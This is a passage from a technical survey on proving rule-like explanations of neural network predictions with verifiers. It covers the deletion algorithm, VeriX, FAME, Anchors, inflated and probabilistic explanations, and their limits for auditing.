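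Sampling did worse than any method of proof. SobolBox, one of the seven programs, treats the network as a black box, runs it on well-spread inputs and searches from there for extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds, an answer its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. On the sentence benchmark, it reported that 816 properties held, and 403 of those answers were wrong with the tolerance and 21 under strict scoring. On Manino's logical formulas, it gave 33 wrong answers out of 100.

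The formulas also show how much harder it is to prove a property than to refute one. PyRAT, a French verifier that came third overall, found a solution for all 50 formulas that had one, but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable. Anyone can check a solution by running the network on it, but a claim that no solution exists depends on the verifier's code being correct. Kaulen and colleagues therefore propose, as a longer-term goal, that verifiers supply a proof with every such claim, which a separate program could check.

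## Proving rules with present-day verifiers

Thrun's method was meant to prove rules of the form "if these inputs lie in these ranges, the class is C". Such rules are now used to explain single predictions. Since about 2018, researchers have used verifiers to find, for one input, a small set of features whose values guarantee the network's class. They call this set an abductive explanation, a sufficient reason or a provably sufficient explanation. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes it as a subset of attributes that "form a rule".

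### Sufficient, minimal and smallest

For a given input, a set of features is provably sufficient if fixing them at their values in that input guarantees that the network gives the same class, whatever values the other features take. The set of all features always qualifies but explains nothing. A sufficient set is a minimal explanation if dropping any one of its features would lose the guarantee.

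A minimal explanation need not be the smallest. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when 2·x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 2, and all three inputs are 1. Fixing x1 alone keeps the output at 1, and so does fixing x2 and x3 together. Both sets are minimal, but the second is twice as large. Finding a smallest explanation can take exponentially many checks, so most methods look for a minimal one instead.

### The deletion algorithm

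Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find minimal explanations of a neural network's predictions by deletion:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in its range.
3. Ask a verifier whether the network gives the same class to every input in the resulting region.
4. If it does, leave the feature free. If not, fix it again.
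5. Go on to the next feature until each has had one turn.

The features still fixed at the end form the explanation. One pass is enough because freeing more features only makes the region larger, so a feature that had to stay fixed early on would have to stay fixed later too.

The background section's perceptron outputs 1 when 6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 − 9 is above 0. For the input with x1, x2 and x3 true and x4 and x5 false, the sum is 5. If the algorithm starts with x5, it runs as follows:

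| Feature to free | Lowest possible sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x5 | 5 − 4 = 1 | Stays free |
| x4 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Stays free |
| x3 | 1 − 4 = −3 | Fixed |
| x2 | 1 − 4 = −3 | Fixed |
| x1 | 1 − 6 = −5 | Fixed |

The explanation is "x1, x2 and x3 are true". If the algorithm frees x3 first, the lowest sum is again 1, so x3 stays free. Freeing x5 as well would reduce the lowest sum to −3, so x5 stays fixed, and the explanation becomes "x1 and x2 are true, x5 is false". Freeing x2 first gives the third rule from the background section. x1 stays fixed in every order, because the sum can fall to −1 when x1 alone is free.

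### Choosing the order

On images, the order in which the algorithm frees pixels affects whether an explanation makes sense to a person. Ignatiev and colleagues explained a network that tells a handwritten 1 from a 3. When their algorithm worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. They concede that this explanation, though logically correct, may give users no reasonable hint about why the network chose the class. Freeing the pixels far from the centre first gave a different explanation of the same prediction.

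*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) changes each pixel on its own, measures the effect on the network's confidence, and then frees the least influential pixels first. On handwritten digits, this left 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. A successor, VeriX+, introduced in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), ranks the pixels by bound propagation instead. For each pixel, it computes how low the predicted class's output could fall if only that pixel varied. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, this order cut the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356.

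Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, object that this reasoning is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation is supposed to reveal. The objection has some merit, but a poor order can only make the explanation longer or less natural, not false.

### What a weak checker does to a rule

A checker that cannot confirm a true rule makes the algorithm fix a feature that could have stayed free. The three-unit network from the section on validity interval analysis has an output of 1.5 for every input. Suppose we explain why its output is below 2.2 at x = y = z = 0.5, and free x, y and z in that order:

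| Checker | Features it frees | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward intervals (Gallant's test) | x | y = 0.5 and z = 0.5 |
| Validity interval analysis | x and y | z = 0.5 |
| Substitution through both layers | x, y and z | No conditions |

All three explanations are true, but only the last is minimal.

Wu and colleagues measured this effect by running VeriX with a complete verifier and with DeepPoly, which propagates bounds without splitting. On digits, the average explanation grew from 181 pixels with the complete verifier to 331 with DeepPoly. On traffic signs it grew only from 357 to 385, because they let the freed pixels vary by 0.5% instead of 5%, and bounds are much tighter over a small region.

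Complete verifiers have the same problem in practice because they run out of time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give an example with nine measurements from a breast cancer data set. The deletion algorithm kept features 6, 7 and 9. The verifier had found a counterexample showing that feature 6 was needed, but it had timed out on features 7 and 9 without showing whether they were needed.

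They therefore label such features "unknown" and let them vary during the later checks. The larger region makes counterexamples easier to find, and the verifier found them for features 8 and 9 in the example. However, the ordinary run had proved that feature 8 could vary as long as feature 7 stayed fixed, so the counterexample for feature 8 depends on feature 7 changing too. The new explanation has four features instead of three.

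### From 20 hidden units to 230,000

Ignatiev and colleagues started with networks that had one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On 12 small data sets with 9 to 32 features, explanations kept 60.5% of the features on average, and the faster of their two solvers usually took less than a second. On the Congressional voting data, which Craven also used, explanations kept an average of 4.6 of the 16 votes, and on one set of heart-disease records they kept 9.2 of 13 features.

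Images are harder, since the algorithm needs a check for every pixel:

| Work and problem | How far freed features may vary | Average explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues, two digits | Whole range | 501 of 784 pixels | 53 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues (VeriX), ten digits | 5% | 181 of 784 pixels | 175 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues (VeriX), traffic signs | 0.5% | 357 of 1,024 pixels | 14 minutes |
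| Wu and colleagues (VeriX+), ten digits | 5% | 101 of 784 pixels | 42 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues (VeriX+), traffic signs | 1% | 356 of 1,024 pixels | 4 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues, ten digits, 230,000 ReLU units | 25% | 452 of 784 pixels | 4 hours |

The rows come from different networks, machines and ranges, so they show only roughly how the field has progressed. The last row is an average over three images. The verifier found no counterexample for any of the 452 pixels, so a much shorter rule may be true, but the verifier could not prove one in the time allowed. With the "unknown" label, the run took 74 minutes and found counterexamples for 207 pixels.

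VeriX+ is faster than VeriX largely because it checks features in batches. It tries to free half of the pixels at once and divides them further only if that fails. On a convolutional network for digits, VeriX+ took 42 seconds per image and VeriX took 439, for explanations of nearly the same length.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, shrink the network instead. They merge hidden units that behave alike, and the smaller network returns ranges guaranteed to contain the original's outputs. Any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. When a check fails, they run the counterexample on the original network. If the class changes, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise they undo some of the merging and try again. This cut the total time by 36% to 56% on three image data sets, though traffic signs still took almost three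 hours per image.

FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, removes the need for an order. Features that can each be freed alone cannot always be freed together, as with x3 and x5 in the perceptron. FAME therefore uses linear bounds, as CROWN does, to compute how much each feature could reduce the predicted class's lead. It can free any group whose reductions add up to no more than the guaranteed lead. The perceptron's lead is 5, and x1 to x5 can reduce it by 6, 4, 4, 0 and 4, so FAME can free x4 and any one of x2, x3 and x5. With several classes, the reductions must stay within the guaranteed lead over each rival. The paper reports the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, a deep image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These explanations are minimal only relative to the linear bounds, so a tighter check might shorten them.

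A network can also be designed to make the proofs easier. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results, so features affect the output separately, as in a perceptron. The method in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) needs only a logarithmic number of verifier calls for such models, and each call checks one of the small networks. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models in which some features interact. That paper describes an efficient exact method for ordinary networks as unlikely and notes that existing verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

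### Ranges instead of exact values

With real-valued features, an explanation such as "cholesterol is 233 and age is 57" covers very few other patients. An inflated explanation replaces each exact value with a range. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) requires each range to be as wide as the guarantee allows. This is the same as Thrun's box-growing search, except that it starts after the algorithm has freed the irrelevant features.

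Suppose the perceptron's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the explanation is x1 = x2 = x3 = 1. With x5 at its worst value of 1, the sum is 6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 13, which equals 1 for these inputs. If we widen x1 first, it can fall to just above 0.83. That uses up the whole margin, so x2 and x3 must stay at 1. Widening the inputs in a different order gives a different box, as in Thrun's search.

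The 2023 method moves the ends of the ranges step by step. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) instead uses a solver to find the limits directly, under the constraint that the prediction does not hold. For x1, that means solving 6·x1 = 5 once.

### Rules accepted by sampling

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses rules of the same form but estimates their reliability instead of proving it. An anchor is a rule for one input that holds with high probability when the other features vary. The program estimates that probability by sampling, as TREPAN does at a leaf, so it works on any classifier without access to the weights. In the paper's user study, people predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort when they had anchors than when they had linear explanations or none.

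Several groups have tested whether anchors are also sufficient in the strict sense. Bassan and colleagues found that at most 25% of anchors were sufficient on any of three image data sets, and only 3% were on CIFAR-10. Anchors took about a second per image, while the proofs took between two minutes and almost three hours. The low percentages are expected, because an anchor is designed to hold for only 95% of samples, so it does not guarantee the prediction.

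Wu and colleagues also laid the pixels of each anchor over other images from the same data set. Of 100 digits, 85 kept their class through ten such changes of background, but only 37 did through 1,000. The network classified one "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. Wu and colleagues credit VeriX with 100% in the same comparison, but its proofs cover changes of at most 5% per pixel on digits and 0.5% on signs, not a completely different background, so the figures for anchors and VeriX do not measure the same thing.

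### Are the rules short enough to read?

A rule with 4.6 votes is easy to read, but one with 452 pixels is too long to read as a list. Users see it as a highlighted region of the picture, which is easier to take in but can still be puzzling. VeriX's explanations of a handwritten 2 include black background pixels, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. This is useful information about the network, though a person might expect only the strokes to matter.

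This line of work has not tested whether these explanations help people. VeriX+ measures size and time and leaves usefulness to humans for future research. Craven similarly used the size of a tree as a proxy for its comprehensibility.

The length of an explanation can also help show whether a prediction is right. For a network that classifies digits, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was right and 399 when it was wrong. A simple classifier that used the length and the network's confidence separated right from wrong predictions with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs. In each case half of the predictions were wrong, so guessing would have scored 50%.

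### Freed features and impossible inputs

If a rule leaves both sex and pregnancy free, its proof has to cover pregnant men. If the network gives even one such impossible input a different class, the rule needs another feature, which makes it longer. TREPAN's instance model also generated impossible inputs, which wasted queries.

One remedy is to limit how far each freed feature can move from its original value, as VeriX does. The rule then becomes "the class stays the same as long as these pixels are fixed and the others change by at most 5%", which is a much weaker claim than "whatever the others do". The limit is also hard to choose. In one image of a 0, a limit of 1% left every pixel free, so the explanation was empty, while a loose limit lets few pixels vary. Small independent changes to each pixel can produce images that no camera would record.

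It is better to add what is known about real inputs to the check. Suppose that in the perceptron's real cases, x5 is never true unless x3 is true. We can then add the constraint x5 ≤ x3. With x1 and x2 true, the sum is 1 + 4·x3 − 4·x5, which is now at least 1, so the explanation needs two conditions instead of three. Thrun's linear programs could already accept such constraints. But the guarantee then covers only inputs that satisfy the constraint, and such constraints are hard to write for photographs.

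Another response is to give up certainty. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) studies explanations that only have to hold with a high enough probability. If x3 and x5 are independent and each is true half of the time, the output is 1 in 75% of the cases where x1 and x2 are true. This shortens the rule, but the percentage, like fidelity, depends on the assumed distribution. Probabilistic explanations are therefore closer to anchors than to Thrun's rules.

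The guarantee also applies only to the predicted class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the model's confidence can vary across the inputs an explanation covers. If the perceptron had a logistic output unit, its output would range from 0.73 to 0.99 over the inputs where x1, x2 and x3 are true.

### One rule for each input

An explanation describes the network around one input, and the next input needs a new one. Anchors share this limitation, as the Alan Turing Institute notes in its summary of the method. Describing the whole network would require collecting explanations until they covered the input space, as Thrun did with his 10,000 rules.

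Provably sufficient explanations also cannot contain M-of-N tests, which makes this worse. If a network's class depends on a 5-of-10 test, an input that meets all ten conditions has 252 minimal explanations. The deletion algorithm returns only one, and a reader cannot tell from it that the others exist.

This also limits what an auditor can conclude from a single explanation. If a loan applicant's explanation leaves out gender, changing gender cannot change the decision while the listed features stay the same. Gender may still matter, because another minimal explanation of the same decision may include it, just as x5 appears in two of the perceptron's three rules. The auditor can find out whether gender alone could change this applicant's decision with one check that fixes every other feature and frees only gender.
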